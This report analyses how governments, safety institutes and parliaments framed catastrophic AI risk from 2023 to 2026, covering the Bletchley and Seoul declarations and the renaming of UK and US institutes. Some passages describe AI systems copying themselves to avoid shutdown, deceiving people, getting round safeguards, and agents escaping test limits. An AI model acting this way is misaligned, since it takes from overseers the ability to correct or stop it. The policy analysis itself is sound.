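# How official government communications have framed catastrophic AI risk since 2023

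## What counts as official communication, and what framing means

Official communication about catastrophic AI risk is what governments, AI safety institutes, security agencies and parliaments tell the public about the risk that advanced AI could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. It became regular in the autumn of 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted a summit on the subject at Bletchley Park and published papers on the risks a week beforehand. Many countries have since produced speeches, joint declarations, strategies, test results and parliamentary inquiries. The people who write these choose which dangers to mention, how grave to make them sound and whose opinion to report, and most readers cannot check the underlying claims.

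The systems at issue are mainly "frontier AI", a term that the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) uses for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available.

### The risks and their causes

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to a whole society. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) puts the threshold at roughly several million deaths, or severe disruption of the world's social and political order. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future, and Chin treats it as a subset of catastrophic risk. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people, for example, would be catastrophic but not existential. Some writers use one term for the whole range. *Global policymakers and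 catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) describes global catastrophic risks as hazards "ruinous, or terminal, to the whole of humanity".

Other terms describe the cause of harm without specifying how severe it is. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a criminal group uses a model to write malicious code. Misalignment is AI behavior that conflicts with what its developers or users intend. It can be trivial. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

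Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. In its active form, the systems undermine oversight, for instance by copying themselves to other computers so that nobody can shut them down. In its passive form, people hand over so many important decisions that they stop overseeing the systems. Misalignment makes the active form more likely, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could also instruct a system to evade control, so misuse and loss of control overlap more than most official lists suggest.

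### How far a text commits a government

A prime minister's speech and a discussion paper commit the government to different degrees, even if both are on the same government website and contain the same sentence about extinction. The table lists the kinds of text roughly from most to least binding.

| Kind of text | Whose words | What it commits the government to |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech or ministerial statement | The government's own | Its stated position, sometimes with money or a promise of law |
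| Signed declaration | Several governments jointly | Wording that every signatory could accept, seldom with legal force |
| Strategy, such as the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 | The government's own | A programme, which a successor may drop |
| Safety institute's report | Technical staff of a public body that tests AI | The findings at most, and no particular response to them |
| Commissioned expert report | Outside experts | Nothing, until a minister adopts it |
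| Discussion paper | Officials writing to inform a debate | Nothing |
| Parliamentary committee report | Members of parliament | Nothing; the government is usually its target |

A September 2026 statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), is a good example of the first row. In it, Britain's minister for AI committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own). Ministers also speak for the government in written answers to members of parliament, though these answers can commit it to very little. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Collins and Elmore, 2026), the opposition MP Victoria Collins asked which aspects of AI security Britain would prioritise during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, and suggested three. The minister, Chris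 Elmore, promised to put AI "at the heart of our G20 Presidency", but took up none of her suggestions and left the details for later.

Where a text is published is a poor guide to its official status. In a letter of 23 September 2026 to the chair of a Commons committee, Narayan (2026) enclosed his own article from the *Times* and wrote that it "sets out the Government's approach to AI regulation". The article therefore has a stronger claim to represent the government's view than many documents on GOV.UK, the government's website. For example, GOV.UK files *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summaries of the Bletchley roundtables, under "Policy paper", but the introduction says that Britain published them as chair of the summit and "not as a UK government policy document". A published speech may also have been edited. The official transcript of Narayan's speech *Building a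 Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) is labelled "exactly as it was delivered", but it includes the word "POLITICAL" in brackets, which departments ordinarily insert where they have cut a party-political passage.

Statements made in parliaments also need careful attribution. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan about AI agents that had escaped their test limits. This was Parliament questioning the government. Witnesses don't speak for the body that invites their testimony. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) gave the view of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, but the hearing's title, "Rogue AI", came from the Senate subcommittee.

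The British papers of October 2023 are harder to classify. The web page for the main one, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), says "It does not represent government policy", and the paper itself adds that its expert reviewers do not necessarily agree with its contents either. Annex A opens with a similar warning. But the government also promoted the papers in a press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), so a reporter could easily take them for the government's own position. In *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, Landi (2023) wrote for the *Independent* that Rishi Sunak had laid out "the Government's evaluation of artificial intelligence". The Journal (2023), an Irish news site, described Annex A more precisely, naming the Government Office for Science as publisher and attributing to "many experts" the view that an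 existential threat was very unlikely. The government can fairly be said to have published and promoted these papers without adopting their conclusions as policy.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which outside experts wrote at the request of governments, raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The British state owns the copyright, and British and Indian ministers supplied forewords, but the report carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government. Governments then restate the report in their own words. For example, the Australian government published a summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, on an official website and chose which examples to include.

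### Framing

*Framing* (Entman, 1993), which researchers on political communication still use as a starting point, defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This promotes a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge those responsible and what remedy to apply. A single sentence can cover several of these four elements, though many sentences cover none. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

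Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021), in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, applied a related idea to 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018. They found a recurring story in which a few large companies dominated AI and neglected society's needs, and a more active state and public would correct this. That story includes both a cause and a remedy, but the documents date from before catastrophic risk became a common topic in government communications.

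Framing differs from lying because every sentence in a frame may be true. A minister who talks for ten minutes about AI-designed pathogens and never mentions jobs deceives nobody, but leaves the audience thinking about only one of the two problems. Framing also differs from tone. A dry technical report and an alarmed speech share a frame if they give the same cause for the danger and call for the same remedy. A government may also name a remedy without having a policy to carry it out. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology, partly to look beyond what policy documents describe. One of them, an author of AI policy, was unsure what the response to a big international crisis involving AI would be.

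Researchers distinguish two kinds of framing, and the difference matters for any claim about effects. Equivalence framing puts the same facts in different words. Entman describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. Of these participants, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Others read the same options in terms of deaths. Under the first programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

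Emphasis framing makes different considerations prominent. In Entman's example, a survey question on AIDS, most respondents supported the rights of people with the disease when the question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

Official texts on AI nearly always differ in emphasis. One government dwells on bioweapons and another on lost jobs, and two texts rarely present identical facts in different words. So if readers of one text become more worried than readers of another, it may be because they learned something rather than because the wording swayed them. Finding a frame in a text also doesn't prove that it influenced anyone. Entman warns that salience depends on what readers already believe, which is why only experiments or surveys can settle whether a frame influenced them.

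### Six questions for an official text

Entman's account suggests a few questions to ask of any official text. Two more are useful because governments often report a danger without quite asserting it: who holds the view, and how far does the text limit the claim? Moral judgement gets no separate question because official texts seldom blame anyone outright, and the judgement usually lies in the choice of cause. These questions can be applied to an invented sentence such as "Some experts warn that advanced AI could one day escape human control, with catastrophic results, so we are investing in better testing."

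| Question | Answer for the invented sentence |
|---|---|
| Severity word: how bad is the harm? | "Catastrophic", which leaves open whether extinction is possible |
| Cause: who or what brings it about? | The AI, which "escapes"; no company or user does anything |
| Attribution: who holds the view? | "Some experts", without names; the government passes the warning on |
| Hedge: how far does the text limit the claim? | "Could" and "one day": possible, and not soon |
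| Remedy: what should happen, and who should act? | The government funds testing; developers have no new duties |
| Omission: what is missing? | Misuse, effects on work, and experts who doubt the scenario |

A government could instead say, "Companies are releasing systems they cannot control, which could be catastrophic, and we will make them stop." This sentence has the same severity word and main hedge as the first, but the cause is now the companies rather than the machine, the government speaks in its own voice, and the remedy is a ban. A researcher who only counted alarming words would score the two sentences alike, which is why Entman objects to that kind of content analysis.

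### A baseline for omissions

Of the six questions, omission is the easiest to abuse, since every text leaves out nearly everything. The charge needs a list of what a text might reasonably have covered. Bengio and colleagues supply one with wide international input, in three categories:

- **Malicious use:** AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks.
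- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems; loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market; risks to human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking among people who lean on AI.

This list is also selective. The 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Chin counts environmental and geopolitical risks among six catastrophic ones, but neither has a heading here. The choice of baseline can determine whether a communication appears to leave something out. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Chin summarises it, the systemic risks are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Ignoring unemployment in a speech would not be an omission by that standard, but it would be under the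 definition used by Bengio and colleagues, who apply "systemic" to broad effects on society.

A text's purpose also affects whether its omissions matter. A speech on cyber defence need not discuss wages, but readers can reasonably ask what a survey of a country's risks leaves out. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed and Jarvis, 2026), a written question and its answer, the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next edition of Britain's National Risk Register, which is such a survey, would include scenarios of AI loss of control.

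### Main dates, 2023 to 2026

- **25 October 2023:** The UK government publishes its discussion paper on frontier AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, which produces the Bletchley Declaration.
- **May 2024:** Seoul hosts the second summit.
- **January 2025:** The first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- **February 2025:** Paris hosts the third summit; Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
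- **July 2025:** The United States publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **February 2026:** The second *International AI Safety Report* appears, and India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- **1 July 2026:** A United Nations scientific panel issues its preliminary report on AI, a date that *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records.
- **7 September 2026:** Narayan reports to Parliament on a summer of incidents with AI agents.
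- **30 September 2026:** A US Senate subcommittee holds its "Rogue AI" hearing, where Painter testifies.
- **12 October 2026:** Britain announces new measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).
- **27 November 2026:** Elmore confirms in a written answer that AI will be central to Britain's G20 presidency.

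## Catastrophic, existential, systemic: the words for severity

The strongest word in the official vocabulary, "extinction", came from a campaign. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, but Meta's leaders had not signed.

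Anyone who signs the statement accepts that some risk of extinction exists and that reducing it deserves priority. It gives no probability, date or cause, so people who fear engineered viruses and people who fear runaway machines could both sign. The organisers kept it short on purpose. They wrote in their preamble, quoted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (DW, 2023), that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. The press release's headline went further than the statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", when the signatories had agreed only that both deserve priority.

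Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence about extinction word for word in her *2023 State of the Union Address* to the European Parliament on 13 September. She attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", but said in her own voice that Europe should not underestimate "the very real threats". She therefore endorsed the view that the threats were serious, but attributed the warning about extinction to the signatories. She called for quick adoption of the AI Act, a law she had promised at the start of her term, and for an international scientific panel like the one on climate change, but proposed nothing aimed specifically at extinction.

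### The British papers of October 2023

The UK government published three documents together on 25 October 2023. They were a main paper, on which eight outside experts commented; Annex A, written by the Government Office for Science; and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which drew partly on intelligence assessments. In the government's press release, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said Britain was the first country "to formally summarise the risks". None of the three documents contains the word "extinction" in its main findings, and their most severe phrases differ a good deal.

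| Document | Basis | Period covered | Gravest wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main paper | Government writers, with comments from eight experts | Present and future models, no end date | Loss of control "could be permanent and catastrophic", a concern of "many experts" |
| Annex A | Talks with more than 50 experts, April to September 2023 | To 2030 | "Insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat |
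| Annex B | Intelligence assessments, research and expert views | To 2025 | "The aggregate risk is significant" |

The main paper divides risks into societal harms (unreliable information, disrupted jobs, bias), misuse (weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation) and loss of control. It uses "catastrophic" only for loss of control, which it also calls "hypothetical and hotly disputed". It does not apply the word to biological weapons, the more familiar route to mass death. A reader could conclude that the only catastrophic risk is also the most speculative one.

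The introduction to the UK government's main paper also claims that "the overarching risk is a loss of trust" in the technology, which would "permanently deny us and future generations" its benefits. This describes people declining to use AI in the language of existential risk, as a permanent loss that also harms future generations. Loss of trust is not one of the paper's three classes of risk, and the paper does not explain why it would be permanent. Annex B raises a similar concern, that "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop people adopting AI. Officials who believe this have a reason to describe dangers calmly, regardless of the evidence.

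Annex A says there is insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. That statement describes the evidence, and it could apply to a danger with an even chance of happening or one chance in a million. Annex A adds that many experts considered the threat "highly unlikely", but on the "probability yardstick" in Annex B that phrase means 10 to 20 per cent. A reader who applied that scale to Annex A would conclude that many experts saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an existential threat. Annex A probably means a much lower chance, since The Journal quoted another passage from it about a "very low likelihood and few plausible routes".

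Newspapers preferred to report what the government couldn't rule out. City AM's *No10* (2023) reported in its headline that the prime minister's office couldn't rule out an existential threat to humanity, but the article named the Government Office for Science and reported that its experts thought the threat highly unlikely.

### Sunak's warning and reassurance

In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the papers "our analysis", despite their disclaimers (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). He covered weapons, terrorism and crime before turning to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of a superintelligence. There he quoted the extinction statement accurately and in full. Quoting it there tied extinction to loss of control, though the signatories had not specified a cause.

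Sunak then told his audience that this was no reason to be "losing sleep" and that some experts "think it will never happen at all". He used the phrase "peace of mind" three times. The warning supported his announcement of an AI Safety Institute, since the state needs its own testers if the danger is real and companies are "marking their own homework". He also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which the reassurance supported, because the state can wait before passing laws if the danger is remote and poorly understood.

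The press soon dropped his attribution to experts. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported the extinction sentence as Sunak's own statement. Heale's *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), in the *Spectator*, suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname. Sunak contributed to this by also saying that leaders had a responsibility to take such warnings seriously and act on them.

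### What the Bletchley signatories affirmed

The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* limited the summit's main focus to misuse and loss of control. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, but said this was "not to minimise" those issues. By late October, though, the programme also included sessions on elections, bias, crime and online safety.

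The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the European Union agreed on 1 November, is broader still. It begins with the benefits of AI and its use in housing, employment, health and justice. The signatories called privacy, fairness, bias and related matters "critically important" before they mentioned frontier AI. They then described risk in increasingly severe terms, writing that AI poses "significant" risks, including in daily life, that "substantial" risks may come from frontier models, and finally that "there is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

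In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of potential catastrophic harm in their own voice, without attributing the warning to "some experts". They named two causes, intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not mention extinction or an existential threat, say how likely catastrophe was or when it might come, or promise legislation. They said countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and that developers of the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

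The declaration also doesn't say who would suffer the catastrophic harm. *UK, US, China, EU Sign Declaration Of AI's Danger*, from the technology news site Silicon UK (2023), reported agreement that AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". The last two words are the reporter's, and they bring the claim much closer to one about extinction. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) encouraged a generous reading by describing the declaration as recognising "a shared consensus" on opportunities and risks. The governments had agreed on a text, but one worried about a very large cyberattack and one worried about human extinction could both sign it, much as people with different fears could sign the statement in May.

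### Two meanings of "existential"

Participants in the summit's discussions used stronger language than the declaration. According to the UK government's summaries, a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk" and repeated Annex A's sentence about ruling out a future one. Another roundtable, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, concluded that known frontier AI was already "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The first group used "existential" to mean a threat to humanity's existence, while the second used it to mean a threat to institutions and principles.

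Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made the second meaning the theme of a speech in London the same day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she said people call AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She then asked whether it is not existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his healthcare plan, or for a family when the father is wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She argued that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

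Harris's argument is a good one for widening the agenda, since a person can lose everything without humanity being in any danger, but it makes "existential" useless as a measure of scale. She had already used the word loosely earlier in the speech, when she described bioweapons that "could endanger the lives of millions". By Chin's definitions, that is catastrophic but well short of existential.

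She was also unusual in speaking of a threat to humanity's existence without attributing the claim to experts. British ministers were more careful in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which they presented to Parliament that November. It attributes to "some experts" the concern that humanity could lose control of AI with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences". This describes existential risk without using the term. In her foreword, Donelan used "existential" only for benefits, writing of "the existential upsides of AI".

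### From "catastrophic" to "severe" at Seoul

The word "catastrophic" no longer appeared in the leaders' text at the second summit, in May 2024. Ten countries and the European Union signed that text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which refers only to "the broad range of risks from AI". The Bletchley summit had been about safety, but at Seoul leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals".

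The next day, ministers at the summit from 27 countries and the European Union issued a longer statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. The ministers described two abilities that could create "severe risks". A model might meaningfully help non-state groups to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations".

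This passage is more demanding than anything in the Bletchley text, although "severe" is a milder word than "catastrophic". A laboratory can test whether a model helps someone make a weapon or copies itself, but someone has to decide which abilities count before anyone can test for "potential for catastrophic harm". The ministers also replaced Bletchley's vague "issues of control" with a list of behaviours. The two texts had somewhat different backers, as China, Brazil and Ireland joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not among the signatories of the ministerial statement.

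### Hard cases

Whether "catastrophic" includes extinction depends on the text. It does in Chin's scheme, but Annex A, as The Journal reported, sets out pathways to "catastrophic" *or* existential risks, as if these were separate. The British habit of pairing "catastrophic" with "permanent" also suggests a distinction, since "permanent" would be redundant if "catastrophic" already implied it. On its own, "catastrophic" is most safely read as allowing for extinction without asserting it, so a minister who signed the Bletchley Declaration could truthfully deny having ever warned of human extinction.

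"Systemic" rarely appears in the summit texts. British officials preferred "societal", which is just as ambiguous. The extinction statement uses "societal-scale risks" for pandemics and nuclear war, while the main British paper uses "societal harms" for biased hiring, lost jobs and unreliable news.

Lists that mix large and small dangers create a different difficulty. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright observed in *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023) that the summit's risks were "cast quite widely", from artificial general intelligence threatening human existence to deepfakes undermining trust. Sunak's office had similarly described a meeting with AI company heads as ranging from disinformation "to existential threats", in an account quoted in the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*.

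A list that puts deepfakes beside engineered pandemics could make deepfakes seem graver, or make pandemics seem like another internet regulation issue. The effect depends largely on whether the writers said how severe and how likely each risk was. The Bletchley signatories partly did, reserving "catastrophic" for harm from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. Annex B lists deepfakes and instructions for building weapons together under "the most significant risks", with cyberattacks at the top. That order makes sense over the annex's 18-month horizon, because fraud and hacking were already happening and a terrorist would still have needed materials and equipment. Over twenty years it might well be different. A reader who sees the list without the horizon will think that British intelligence considers deepfakes as serious as nerve agents.

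### The dispute over "frontier AI"

The term "frontier AI" was only a few months old when the British government adopted it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) defined it as highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Later that month Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* described the term as not yet widely accepted. The British definition left out the clause about danger and defined frontier AI only by comparison with the most advanced models.

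This change made the term less alarming and less stable. A model that was at the frontier in October 2023 is far behind it today, though it is no safer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* also defines a frontier model by comparison, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

Critics objected to the word "frontier" and to the agenda that came with it. *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept* (2023), on the blog Making Science Public, quotes Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complaining that the government had let the AI industry set its terms. *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), on the blog Schneier on Security, argues that talk of frontiers gave people permission for land grabs and exploitation in American history, and could do the same for AI companies. A forum post,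 *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, makes the milder point that the word suggests discovery and may make those who use it seem sympathetic to industry.

The definition of frontier AI also affects which harms a summit discusses. Harris's examples include a person who loses a healthcare plan because of an algorithm and a man wrongly jailed because of facial recognition. Neither harm requires a general-purpose model, so a summit on frontier AI can leave both out without anyone arguing that they are unimportant. The Bletchley signatories reduced this problem a little by adding "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm.

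A related charge is that extinction language advertises the power of the product. The British government's own scientists gave this some support in Annex A, where they noted that many experts who expect artificial general intelligence soon "have a commercial interest" in it, and that companies need people to believe in a model's power to attract investment. Sunak's policy also fits the charge, since his government described the developers' technology in dramatic terms but imposed no new law on them.

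Defenders of the language can reply that a financial motive for a warning doesn't make it false. The signatories of the extinction statement included many academics, among them specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and the absence of Meta's leaders suggests that the industry had no shared position. The Center for AI Safety itself wrote that it was "crucial" to address the harms people already suffer. A company would also have been unlikely to write the British papers. The main one covers societal harms before misuse or loss of control and criticises weak incentives for safety. Annex A describes the danger that the makers of a few closed models could gain disproportionate influence over their own regulation.

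Stilgoe's complaint is therefore strongest against the summit's name and original scope, which set aside harms from ordinary AI systems. It is weaker against the texts the summit produced, all of which mention present harms, some at length. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether hearing about extinction makes the public care less about those harms.

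## Misuse and national security: from "safety" to "security"

Misuse is the catastrophic risk that governments find easiest to describe, because the story is familiar. A criminal, terrorist or hostile state causes the harm on purpose, which is obviously wrong, and the state already employs police officers, spies and weapons scientists to stop such people. Loss of control is harder to describe because nobody intends the harm and no ministry has long experience of preventing it. The people most plausibly at fault would be the developers, whose cooperation governments need in order to test their models.

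Misuse is also easier to test than loss of control. Scientists can test whether novices with a chatbot write better laboratory instructions than those with only a search engine. No experiment can show as directly that a future system would escape its operators.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

Describing AI mainly as a weapon for attackers can lead to what international relations scholars call securitisation. This is when someone with authority argues that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, usually the nation, and asks an audience to accept security measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy. The attempt succeeds if it persuades the audience, whether or not the danger is real.

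*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes two ways of framing AI as a security issue and contrasts both with ordinary politics.

| Frame | What the text describes | What it justifies | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something valuable, often from a named adversary | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | A 2019 report by the US National Security Commission on AI |
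| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | President Biden's executive order on AI, October 2023 |
| Ordinary politics | An issue that people can manage and adjust | Trade-offs with other goods | A US State Department statement, September 2024 |

The same danger can be framed in security terms as a threat ("Hostile states are using AI to attack our hospitals") or as a risk ("More capable models make serious attacks on hospitals more likely, so we will test them before release").

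The study covers 25 American "speech acts": government documents, statements by technical organisations and experts, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. The researchers tagged passages with 30 codes, counted how often each code appeared and which appeared together, and interpreted the passages in context. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255.

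Government bodies differed a good deal in how much attention they gave to militarisation and regulation. In the commission's report, which mentions China 696 times, militarisation accounted for 10.67 per cent of the coded passages and regulation for 3.34 per cent. In Biden's order, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent. Most of the technical organisations wanted to protect humanity as a whole rather than one nation, which the researchers call macrosecuritisation. They class the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 as a threat text of this kind, so a threat frame does not strictly need an enemy. They also found that "catastrophic" overlapped with "control" 41 times and never with "militarization", which suggests that texts about military rivalry and texts about catastrophe were largely separate.

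Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the differences within government mainly to institutions, since a national security commission will naturally look for adversaries. But the two documents they compare most closely were also written four years apart, before and after ChatGPT's release, and under different presidencies. They consider whether the change of presidency explains the differences and call that explanation inconclusive. They also chose government documents that explicitly discussed security, technological risks or emerging threats, so the study can't show how common security language is in official writing on AI generally. None of the texts is later than 2024, so the study misses the two best-known changes of vocabulary, which came in 2025.

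### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Days earlier, J. D. Vance, the US vice president, had told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications" and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

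The government described the change in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Its press officers wrote of a "reset" and a "revitalised" institute. In the same document, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle's written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), went further, saying that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". That claim is doubtful, since eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the exclusion of bias and free speech a significant departure from the original mandate of November 2023, which had included social harms.

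In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) also justified the change by saying that it matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", but he cited no evidence of what the public expected. He said his department was addressing bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination. The government therefore continued to work on bias, but its main team for testing frontier models no longer focused on it.

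The government mentioned loss of control when describing the institute's remit to Members of Parliament, but not in the press release. The press release listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which require a human perpetrator. In both the statement and the letter, Kyle added that risks might come "from the models themselves", citing the *International AI Safety Report*.

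### The American renaming

The American institute nearly kept "safety" in its name. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead.

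In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also said that CAISI would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Paulo Carvao of the Harvard Kennedy School called this language "somewhat contradictory" the next day (Carvao, 2025). Lutnick may have meant that the old standards were a pretext and the new ones are genuine, but he did not specify either set of standards.

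| | UK AI Security Institute, February 2025 | US CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks named | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
| Other tasks named | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office; tests of models from any country | Voluntary standards; comparisons of US and adversary systems; resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
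| Dropped or absent | Bias and free speech, explicitly; loss of control missing from the press release | "Safety" in the name; no mention of bias or loss of control |

The Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The phrase seems to exclude speculative dangers, and the department's examples don't include loss of control. But the criterion would still cover at least some of the abilities that could lead to it, because testers can demonstrate that a model copies itself to another computer, just as they can demonstrate that it finds a flaw in software.

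Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute continuing its "core mission under a new name" and credited bipartisan support for this. In July, Carvao (2025) saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Both views could be right if the testers kept their jobs while their superiors changed the purpose of the tests. The instruction to resist foreign regulation supports Carvao's view, since it protects American companies rather than people AI might harm.

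Later American renamings are easier to judge. In May 2026 the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations, became the NIST AI Consortium, named after the standards agency that runs it. Its programme changed along with its name. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported that it would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. In September, President Trump began a campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the State Department soon ordered the new term for its emails, speeches and websites (DiMolfetta and Heckman, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* kept the remit of June 2025 almost word for word, but replaced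 "AI" with "SI" throughout.

That last change had no visible effect on the centre's duties, but it removed a term from the discussion of catastrophic risk. In 2023, Rishi Sunak had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that humanity might lose control of. American officials now apply the term to any commercial chatbot. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a briefing on 13 November at which a reporter asked whether an AI error might have grounded every flight in the country. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, first corrected the reporter's terminology.

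### Whether the content changed in Britain

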